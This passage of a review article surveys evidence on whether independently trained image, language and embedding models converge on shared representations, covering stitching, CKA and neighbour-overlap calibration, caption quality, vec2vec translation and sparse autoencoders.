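The hybrid usually counts as a success if it is about as accurate as B alone. Researchers have often taken success to mean that the networks contain similar information.

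Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network to name the colour of plain coloured patches and another to read grey handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0 percent accuracy. They then used a stitch to connect the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, and trained the stitch on coloured patches, with one digit as the correct answer for each colour. The hybrid was 100 percent accurate wherever they joined the networks. The patches contained no digits, so the colour network couldn't have passed on any information about digit shapes. The stitch had learned, for example, to turn the colour network's representation of red into something the digit network's later layers classify as a 0.

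Even random vectors can pass the stitching test. Smith and colleagues replaced the early layers of a photograph classifier with clusters of random vectors, one cluster for each class. The hybrid reached 100 percent accuracy at the later joins, compared with 76 percent for the original classifier on real photographs, but stayed below 5 percent at the two earliest joins. Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works largely because the vectors fall into well-separated groups, whatever the groups are based on.

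These experiments departed from usual practice by training the stitch on a different task from the one the receiving network had learned. But a colour-based network also passed the usual test, on digits whose background colour corresponded to the digit, although it might have transmitted some information about shape there. A successful stitch close to the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks contain the same information. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map.

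The way researchers train the stitch also matters. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training it to produce the right final outputs is too lenient, because the stitch can exploit quirks in how the later layers produce those outputs. Training it to copy B's vectors at the join can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the later layers never use. The paper proposes training the hybrid to reproduce B's activity in every layer from the join to the second-to-last. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control, to see how much the stitch can learn by itself.

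### Why larger networks can look more alike by chance

Gröger and colleagues found two sources of false similarity in the usual measurement procedure. Both grow with network size, so they can make larger networks appear more alike, as the convergence claim predicts, even when they aren't.

One source is width. Suppose both networks produce independent random numbers, with n items and d neurons each. The top of the CKA formula depends on how strongly each neuron in A varies together with each neuron in B. The true value is zero for every pair of neurons, but in a limited sample it is almost never exactly zero, and the formula squares it, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. There are d² pairs, each contributing 1/(n − 1) on average. After division by the bottom of the formula, which is roughly d + d²/n on the same scale, CKA comes out at about

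d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items and 1,024 neurons, two unrelated networks score about 0.5, and with 8,192 neurons they score about 0.89. These figures assume that activations vary equally in every direction. Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers this baseline, so researchers should estimate it from their own data.

Width also inflates the score of networks that are similar. Gröger and colleagues proved this for pairs of random representations with a partly shared signal. If the number of items stays fixed and the width keeps growing, measured CKA approaches 1 no matter how weak the shared signal is.

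Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) doesn't depend on width. RSA also stayed near zero for unrelated data in their simulations.

The other source is depth. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. When a study reports only the best pair's score, having more pairs tends to raise that score by chance. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers with random numbers, the best CKA score was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two effects often occur together.

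### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Permutation calibration estimates how high a score would be if the networks had nothing to do with each other. It works with any score, including a maximum over many layers:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers with the items correctly matched, and keep the maximum.
2. Put network B's items in a random order, so that the picture of the dog may now be paired with the caption for the jellyfish. Use this same order for all of B's layers.
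3. Calculate the score for every pair of layers again and keep the new maximum, even if it comes from a different pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with the real one, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold, τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, (real maximum − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

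Step 2 uses a single order for all layers because the layers of a real network are related. If each layer had its own order, the shuffled scores would be more independent of one another than the real ones. Their maximum would then tend to be too high, and the test would miss some real similarity. Step 3 needs a new maximum because the real result was also the highest of many scores. Shuffling only the highest-scoring pair would compare that result with individual scores instead of maximums, and the threshold would be too low. Gröger and colleagues confirmed that calibrating each pair of layers separately still leaves an inflated maximum.

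If the best CKA score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17. A neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes (0.15 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 0.13. The raw scores differ by a factor of four, but the calibrated scores are close. In the comparison of image and language networks, calibration removed most of the apparent growth in CKA but left the growth in neighbour overlap.

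The method takes little compute because the networks don't have to process the items again. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

Shuffling also gives a p-value, which is the share of the 201 values that are at least as high as the real one. A low p-value shows that the networks have something in common, but it could be trivial. For example, two image networks that sorted photographs by brightness alone would get a low p-value.

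The method also assumes that the items are interchangeable. Suppose the 1,024 items are frames from 64 videos, with 16 nearly identical frames from each. Almost any two networks will place a frame closest to the 15 others from the same video. With k = 10, even two networks whose representations are otherwise unrelated will share 10 × 10/15 = 6.7 neighbours per frame on average, an overlap of about 0.67. Shuffling individual frames breaks up these groups and produces a threshold far below 0.67, so calibration doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers can remove the near-duplicates or shuffle whole videos.

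### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items | CKA falls as researchers add items, and random numbers in a table of the same size score almost as high | Use many more items than neurons, or calibrate |
| Only the best layer reported | The winning pair of layers changes with the sample of items, and deeper networks score higher even after shuffling | Publish the scores for all pairs of layers and calibrate the maximum |
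| A learned stitching layer does the work | A stitch from an untrained network or from clustered noise is about as accurate | Report these controls next to the main result |
| Near-duplicate items | The overlap is high even for untrained networks and drops when the duplicates are gone | Remove the duplicates or shuffle them as groups |
| No same-modality comparison | A score between pictures and text appears alone, with nothing to show whether it is large | Score pairs of image networks and pairs of language networks on the same items |

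The lack of a comparison within one modality is easy to overlook because the score itself may be correct. Suppose an image network and a language network have a calibrated overlap of 0.15. If two good image networks reach only 0.20 on the same pictures, replacing one with the language network lowers the overlap only slightly. If they reach 0.80, the language network lacks most of what the image networks have in common. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks with one another, but on 1,000 photographs of places instead of the Wikipedia pictures. The scores from the two experiments therefore can't be compared directly to measure how much similarity is lost between pictures and text.

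## Testing convergence between vision and language models

Comparing vision and language models is a hard test of the convergence claim because a network trained only on images and one trained only on text receive different kinds of input. The tests so far compare networks that developers had already trained for other purposes. The larger networks often also had more layers and more training data, so researchers can find a trend in these tests but can rarely determine what caused it.

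### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared their 78 image networks with one another. They tested each network on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80 percent of the best score among the 78. Networks that solved many tasks had higher neighbour overlap with one another than networks that solved few. But 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, trained on dozens of different collections of real and synthetic images. Some of the differences among the weak networks may therefore come from unusual training images rather than from weakness.

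The main experiment paired image networks of several kinds and sizes with language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours, measured at the best-matching pair of layers, rose almost linearly with the language model's score at predicting text. Better image networks also matched the language models more closely.

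However, the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and full overlap is noise or a major difference.

Two smaller results fit the explanations in the earlier sections. The image networks most similar to the language models were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Further training on plain image classification made them less similar, as expected if a network's representation depends on what it has to predict. Huh and colleagues also had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Overlap was higher with longer captions, as expected from the co-occurrence argument.

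They also varied the neighbourhood size, using a hybrid of CKA and neighbour overlap. The trend was clear when the score covered only close neighbours and became inconclusive as the neighbourhood grew towards all 1,024 items. Most of the later dispute is about how to interpret this difference.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 image networks, which makes 204 pairs, and calibrated every score by shuffling. They then calculated how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability:

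| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (what remains after rotating one representation onto the other as well as possible) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was a side effect of the networks being wider and deeper, while the convergence in neighbours was real. A version of CKA that responds only to very close items showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which items are near but not in how near they are. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim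 than the Platonic one, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

Shi and colleagues object that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer. It depends on the effective number of directions, P, along which a layer's vectors vary:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if each network has 100 effective directions and about 0.29 if each has 300. Calibrating the maximum score over all layers subtracts roughly the largest chance level among the layers, even if the best real match is in a different layer.

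For example, suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a larger one has a best CKA of 0.50, both in middle layers with a chance level of 0.10. The small model's chance level is no higher in any other layer, but the larger model's is 0.30 in one late layer. Calibrating the maximum gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.33 for the small model and (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.29 for the larger one. The larger model would have scored (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44 on its middle layers alone, so it falls behind the small model because of a late layer that did not produce its best CKA.

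Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with image networks:

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. Two of the families had only three sizes, too few to rule out chance, and a prediction the researchers had recorded in advance for Pythia failed. Still, the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 leaves open whether overall geometry has stopped converging.

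The trend in neighbour overlap can also depend on how the vectors are processed. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found that overlap rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84) when they trimmed extreme entries from the vectors, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell with size (−0.92) when they didn't.

### Adding more pictures

Koepke and colleagues suspected that 1,024 pictures were enough to test only for rough similarity. They kept the same pictures and captions as queries but took the neighbours from much larger galleries, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web. The image network was DINOv2, which Meta had trained on photographs without captions, and the language model was a version of OpenLLaMA.

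The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The values for 15 million items are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours. But many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

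The overlap falls because both networks find closer neighbours in a larger gallery, and they find different ones. For example, the image network may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make, and both matches are reasonable.

Koepke and colleagues ran the same test within each modality to check whether overlap always collapses in large galleries. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of about 0.6 for the single nearest neighbour at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different training methods, overlapped less than these pairs, but their overlap was still much steadier than that of the picture–text pair. Poor captions weren't the main cause of the picture–text decline. When an AI model rewrote the million captions as descriptions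 of about 500 words, the overlap was higher at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew. Overlap fell in the same way when video and sound networks were paired with a language model.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger gallery. In their test on up to 16,384 photographs, each doubling of the gallery reduced the overlap between image and language networks by about a third. The reduction was about 14 percent for two image networks and less than 1 percent for two language models that differed only in their random starting values. This supports both accounts. A larger gallery tests finer detail, but two identical networks would overlap completely at any size, so the steep fall also shows that image and language networks organise that detail differently.

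### Is ten out of 1,024 local?

Much of the conflict between the Aristotelian hypothesis and Koepke and colleagues is about what counts as "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1 percent. Gröger and colleagues call this local because CKA uses every pair of items, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because even the nearest few of 1,024 varied pictures may have little in common with the query.

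The overlap depends heavily on how long the lists are relative to the number of items of the same kind in the gallery. Suppose two networks both recognise cars but completely disagree about which cars resemble each other. If the gallery contains 12 cars, there are only 11 others to list for each car, so the networks' lists of ten must share at least nine. The overlap is then at least 0.9, even though the networks share only the ability to recognise cars. In a gallery a hundred times larger, with 1,200 cars, the lists would share only 10 × 10/1,199 = 0.08 cars on average, an overlap of 0.008. If the lists also grew a hundredfold, to 1,000 cars each, the average overlap would be 0.83.

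Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stayed stable, up to 15 million items, when the number of neighbours grew with the gallery so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent. Better language models matched DINOv2 more closely when the score covered the nearest 1 percent of a million items, but not when it covered the nearest ten items. Shi and colleagues also found that the score depends mainly on the share of the gallery covered. At the same share, scores for ten and for 100 neighbours differed by no more than 4 percent.

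Gröger and colleagues were therefore right that the trend in neighbour overlap persists, but "local" is a misleading name for what they measured. Their result supports convergence on an item's broad category, though it doesn't show that models converge on which items within that category are most alike.

Koepke and colleagues tested this finer level directly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using captions of various lengths written by an AI model. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and used pairs of image networks as a reference. DINOv2 paired with a language model scored 83 to 92 percent as high as the image pairs on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, but only 51 to 58 percent as high on RSA, which ranks all the distances. Longer captions helped up to 100 to 250 words and made little difference after that.

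When the representations were reduced to the three directions along which the items varied most, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Including all the other directions lowered it to 0.55, but lowered the score between two image networks, or between two language models, by at most 0.02. The other directions therefore contain more than noise, since networks of the same kind match on them.

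One ImageNet result, however, suggests that the networks agree on some finer distinctions as well as on categories. Within single classes, the picture–text pairs scored 77 to 85 percent as high as the image pairs. For the averages of whole classes, the picture–text score was 0.79, or 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar image pair. By this comparison, the networks matched almost as well within classes as between them.

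Nobody trained DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA to be different, yet their fine structure still differs. So at least between pictures and text, this kind of difference has not needed to be preserved on purpose.

### Who is near whom, and how near

If neighbour overlap shows a trend and CKA doesn't, the reason could be that CKA covers all the items or that it takes distances into account. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tests these explanations separately on the same 204 pairs of models, using its spanning-tree overlap to measure structure across the whole collection.

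Tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and pairs of models that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other (rank correlation 0.968). The paper concludes that relations between items converge globally as well as locally.

It then adds distances to both scores. A shared link now counts fully only if it has the same length in both networks, after a correction for overall scale. Otherwise its weight is

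exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. For a link that is 10 percent longer in one network, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original, calibrated similarity remained on average:

| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

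Some of this loss is inevitable, since a stricter rule can only lower the score. But the score also rose less with capability as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. More capable models agree more about which items are near each other, but their agreement on how near improves much less. The same pattern appeared with video and text, and with a different distance measure.

The claim about global structure is weaker than the one about distances. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the earlier example with six animals, four of the five links in network A's tree are of this kind, the exception being the link between the cat and the trout. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that image and language networks had in common, so tree overlap mostly repeats the overlap for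 a single nearest neighbour. Matches among the remaining links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but it was unclear whether they increased with model size, so the tree results don't yet establish that global structure converges with capability.

Shi and colleagues offer a way to put all these findings in order. They call one test of similarity stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. Four of the tests form a chain, starting with the strongest:

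1. The networks have the same distances between all items.
2. They put all the distances in the same order, from shortest to longest.
3. For each item, they rank all the other items in the same order of closeness.
4. For each item, they have the same k nearest neighbours.

Two models that pass the second test must have the same spanning tree, but passing the third or fourth does not guarantee this. The spanning-tree condition is on a separate branch, so the conditions form a lattice rather than a single sequence. The idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument would pass the first test. In their experiments, Huh and colleagues used the fourth test and looked only for partial agreement.

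Two networks could fail the first test for a harmless reason, such as every distance in one being the square of the same distance in the other. Every ranking and every neighbour would still match. Shi and colleagues checked whether something like this explains the gap between image and language networks. They first adjusted for scale and a constant shift, then allowed any distortion that keeps the distances in order. In a typical pair, the second step explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the difference. Image and language networks therefore differ in which items are closer together, not just in the units of distance.

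### Newer models and cleaner captions

The strongest language model in the original study was Llama-3-70B, from 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, old and new, to see whether the trend had continued. They fitted a line to the models from the original study and used it to predict how similar newer models would be to DINOv2 on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the newer models' average.

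When ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, worse than guessing the average. The newer models scored higher on these tests but came no closer to DINOv2 than the highest point on the old trend line. Excluding models with post-training didn't improve the fit. The trend partly continued for HellaSwag (R² = 0.30) and for predicting Wikipedia text (R² = 0.49), which are closer to what language models do in pretraining. However, many recent models score near the top on such tests, which leaves little room to see a trend.

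Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that the captions are part of the problem. Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about what a picture shows. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several collections of 1,024 pairs, and measured ability by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Captions | Correlation between exam score and neighbour overlap |
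|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26, not statistically significant |
| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, human-written) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The last row suggests that quality matters more than length. On DOCCI, overlap also correlated with scores on a science exam (0.73) but not significantly with scores on GSM8K's mathematics problems, perhaps because being good at arithmetic has little to do with knowing what things look like.

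The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues asked whether the newest models continue the trend seen in earlier ones, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether better models overlap more across a group that includes weak, older ones. Both results would occur if overlap rises as models improve and then levels off. The sample also has only 21 models, so a correlation of 0.66 has a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.85, which includes the 0.46 for Wikipedia. Cleaner captions probably reveal more similarity, but testing only the newest models, on clean captions and with a large gallery, would be more conclusive.

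Herbst and colleagues also compared networks within one modality on the same items, which the original study did not do. With detailed or concise human-written captions, the best pairings of an image network with a language model overlapped by more than 0.3, about twice the original maximum. This was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match each other. Pairs of networks for the same modality still reached about 0.5. For Wikipedia pictures, the best layers of DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B overlapped by 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two image networks.

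The similarity appeared mainly in the later layers of each network, though it was never strongest in the last one. The language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 were enough to capture most of the similarity.

### Correcting for what captions leave out

Two people who describe the same photograph will mention different things. If a language model gives their captions very different vectors, it will seem to disagree with an image network even if it represents the scene well on average. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses several captions of each picture to separate the two effects:

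measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × caption reliability

The corrected CKA compares the average representation of each scene. Caption reliability is 1 if a model gives all captions of a scene the same vector, and it falls as the vectors spread out. For still photographs, image reliability is 1, because the image network always receives the same file. The table shows the results for DINOv2 and four language models on 3,200 photographs from COCO, a collection with at least five human captions per picture:

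| Language model | Measured CKA | Caption reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (22 million weights) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 |

MiniLM, a small model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, seems to match the image network best. Its lead disappears after the correction because it came mostly from MiniLM's lower sensitivity to wording. The larger Pythia model seems to match worse than the smaller one, but only because its vectors depend more on the exact wording of the caption.

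To check the method, Kutlu used two captions for each of 5,000 video clips to predict the CKA that averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions would produce. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar check on COCO, with fewer captions and different pictures for the prediction and the test, did not reach the precision Kutlu had set in advance. The correction also can't recover what caption writers all tend to leave out.

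Noisy captions also explain part of the low neighbour overlap. Averaging the vectors of five captions raised the overlap from 0.118 to 0.211 for the larger Pythia model on COCO. With 20 captions per video clip, it rose from 0.038 to 0.154.

The corrected scores give weaker support to the claim that similarity grows with capability. In Pythia, corrected CKA rose slightly with size on photographs and stayed flat on video. In Qwen2.5, it showed no clear trend on photographs, and in BLOOM it rose, although about two thirds of the raw increase came from reliability. Kutlu's raw scores for Pythia also fell with size, while those of Shi and colleagues rose. The two studies used different pictures, layers and ways of preparing the vectors, and nobody has yet shown which difference reversed the trend.

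Kutlu also found that shared input raises scores within one modality. Two language models that read the same caption share its wording as well as the scene it describes. Their typical raw CKA was 0.574 for the same caption and 0.193 for different captions of the same picture. The high scores that Koepke, Herbst and their colleagues report for pairs of language models therefore partly reflect shared input. Even with different captions, though, pairs of language models typically reached 0.865 after the correction for reliability, well above the values for pictures and text in the table.

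Other image networks are a less demanding reference. On photographs, the larger Pythia model's corrected score was 0.672, close to the 0.679 between DINOv2 and the most similar image network from another family. On video, the corresponding scores were 0.546 and 0.684. DINOv2 scored only about 0.12 with networks trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, so two image networks can be much less alike than an image network and a language model.

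### Where the claims stand in late 2026

| Claim | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained image and language networks are more alike than chance | All 204 pairs passed the shuffling test in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | None of the re-tests contradicts it | Established for the models tested |
| They agree on broad categories | Overlap for the nearest 1 percent stays stable up to 15 million items (Koepke and colleagues) | Agreement is still below the level within one modality | Well supported, but incomplete |
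| Better language models match image networks more closely | Neighbour overlap keeps its correlation of about 0.85 after calibration (Gröger and colleagues); 0.66 on clean captions (Herbst and colleagues) | Newer models don't continue the trend on reasoning tests (Koepke and colleagues); trimming extreme entries can decide its direction (Shi and colleagues) | Supported for older models, disputed for the newest |
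| They converge on fine detail | Better captions and averages of several captions raise overlap (Kutlu) | Overlap for ten neighbours falls from 0.135 to 0.008 in a large gallery (Koepke and colleagues) | Not supported |
| Their overall geometry converges | Calibrated CKA keeps the direction of its trend at fixed layers (Shi and colleagues) | The correlation with ability falls from 0.86 to 0.45 for the best layers (Gröger and colleagues) | Open |
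| They converge on exact distances | Huh and colleagues' argument for idealised learners | The trend flattens as the distance rule becomes stricter (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*) | Little evidence |
| They are as alike as networks of one modality | On photographs, 0.672 against 0.679 for the best image pair from different families (Kutlu) | Overlap just above 0.3 against about 0.5 (Herbst and colleagues) | False in most comparisons; depends on the reference |

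## Testing convergence among models of one kind, and between models and brains

Models that take the same kind of input agree more than an image model and a language model do, and across more of their layers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports a neighbour overlap of about 0.5 between two language models across many pairs of early and middle layers, whereas image and language networks matched mainly in their later layers. Kutlu showed that part of the agreement between language models comes from the wording that both read. A more demanding test is to translate one model's vectors into another's and check whether they end up in the right place.

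### Translating between text models without examples

A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, which search software uses to find passages with similar meanings. If two models embed the same passages, a program can use the matching pairs of vectors to learn how to translate one model's vectors into the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns a translation without matching pairs. It receives a million vectors from each model, all from different passages.

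This can work only if the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same shape, so that one way of laying the first over the second fits better than the others. To find it, vec2vec trains a network that passes vectors from both models through a shared space. The training rewards four things:

1. Translated vectors look genuine to a second network, which is learning to tell them from real ones. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
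2. A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model comes back unchanged.
3. A vector that goes to the other model and back also comes back unchanged.
4. The inner products between vectors stay the same after translation.

Accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 percent to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the third requirement, the fourth requirement, or the contest in the shared space.

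They scored a translation as correct if the nearest real vector belonged to the same passage. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets. Three of the five text models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, so the table separates those pairs from the rest:

| Test material | Both models built on BERT | Models built on different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, as in training | 99–100% | 82–100% |
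| Tweets | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 46–100% | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia passages, with CLIP as one of the models | – | 0–72% |

The first column is weak evidence of convergence. On Wikipedia passages, the BERT-based models' vectors already matched 99 to 100 percent of the time without translation, probably because the models share an ancestor. The second column is stronger evidence, since untranslated vectors there matched about as often as random ones. But the results for medical records show that a translation learned on one kind of text can fail on another.

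Good translations also create a security risk. An attacker who steals a database of vectors can translate them into the space of a known model and partly reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information from up to 80 percent of a sample of 50 company emails.

The method turned out to be unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained each translator from several random starting points and kept the best. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all starting points instead, because a user without matching pairs can't tell which run succeeded. It measured the share of wrong candidates ranked above the right one, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for a random one. Across ten pairs of text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41, and five pairs were close to 0.5. That study used 250,000 passages per side instead of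 a million, but this probably explains little of the difference, since one translator in the original study still reached 81 percent accuracy with only 50,000 vectors from one of its two models.

The failures came from the search, not from a lack of shared structure. Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaced the trained network with a linear map. The method groups each model's vectors into 20 or 30 clusters, finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them, and refines the map. It reached 96 to 100 percent accuracy on all 20 translations in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Schnaus and colleagues reduced the average ranking error to 0.0000 with a similar method.

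A translated vector can match the correct passage and still differ from its target. In Dar's experiment, the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.49 to 0.71, partly because Dar had first subtracted the average vector. With hundreds of dimensions, a similarity of 0.5 is usually enough to distinguish the target from 8,191 wrong candidates. Text models therefore share enough geometry to identify a passage, but each places it somewhat differently.

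The same approach finds much less in common between images and text. Schnaus and colleagues' method had an average ranking error of 0.154 on photographs and captions, so on average about 6,200 of 40,503 wrong captions ranked above the right one. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced the error to 0.0099, or about 400 captions, by merging seven image representations into one space and three text representations into another before searching for a map between the two. The merged spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than any single image–text pair (0.48 to 0.68). Merging probably helps because each model's peculiarities partly cancel out, which suggests that those peculiarities hide some of what image and text models have in common.

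### From whole vectors to single neurons

Two models can have the same geometry without having any neurons in common, because rotating a model's representation space mixes the neurons together but leaves every distance unchanged. In 2023, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for neurons that do match. They found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same concepts in independently trained vision models, according to Schnaus and colleagues.

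In language models, neurons that recur from one training run to another seem to be rare. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random starting values. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the versions.

One explanation is that neurons are the wrong unit, since a single neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to split a model's vectors into simpler parts. It learns a long list of directions, called features, usually many more than the vector has entries. It then rebuilds each vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

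h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here d₁ to d_m are the directions, and nearly all of the weights z₁ to z_m are zero for any one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. For a sentence about a dog in the snow, the active features might be "dog", "winter" and "outdoors".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features across seeds.

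This result reflects differences between autoencoders trained on a single language model, so it isn't evidence that language models diverge. Suppose the model uses 400,000 concepts and each autoencoder has room for 131,000 of them. If two autoencoders picked their concepts at random, they would share about 33 percent, even if every feature were real. Autoencoders can also divide the same material in different ways. One might have a feature for dogs and another for cats, while a second autoencoder has one for pets and one for wild animals. Paulo and Belrose also found that an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the weights, was more stable than one that keeps a fixed number of the largest. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

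A comparison of two models by their features therefore needs a control, which is to compare two autoencoders trained on the same model. If those share 30 percent of their features, a score of 25 percent between different models would be high. Collections of features can also agree when individual features don't match one to one. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that sparse features often matched better between images and text than the original vectors did.

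### World models and models of matter

Most of these comparisons involve models of text or still images. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict what happens next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each system had a fixed image encoder and a trainable predictor, which used the encoder's vectors and a planned action to predict the next vectors. The predictors all had the same design, but the encoders were trained in different ways.

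The encoders already resembled one another somewhat. After one round of training, the predictors were mostly less alike than their encoders were. By the tenth round the predictors had often become more alike, especially when the encoders were transformers. They did not generally become more like their own encoders over the same period, so the added similarity seems to come from learning the same environment.

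Only the predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed unlike the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the design. But the ResNet system was also the worst planner on most tasks. It succeeded in 26 percent of attempts to push a block into place, compared with 90 percent for the best system, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the predictor differed because of its design or because it was a poor model.

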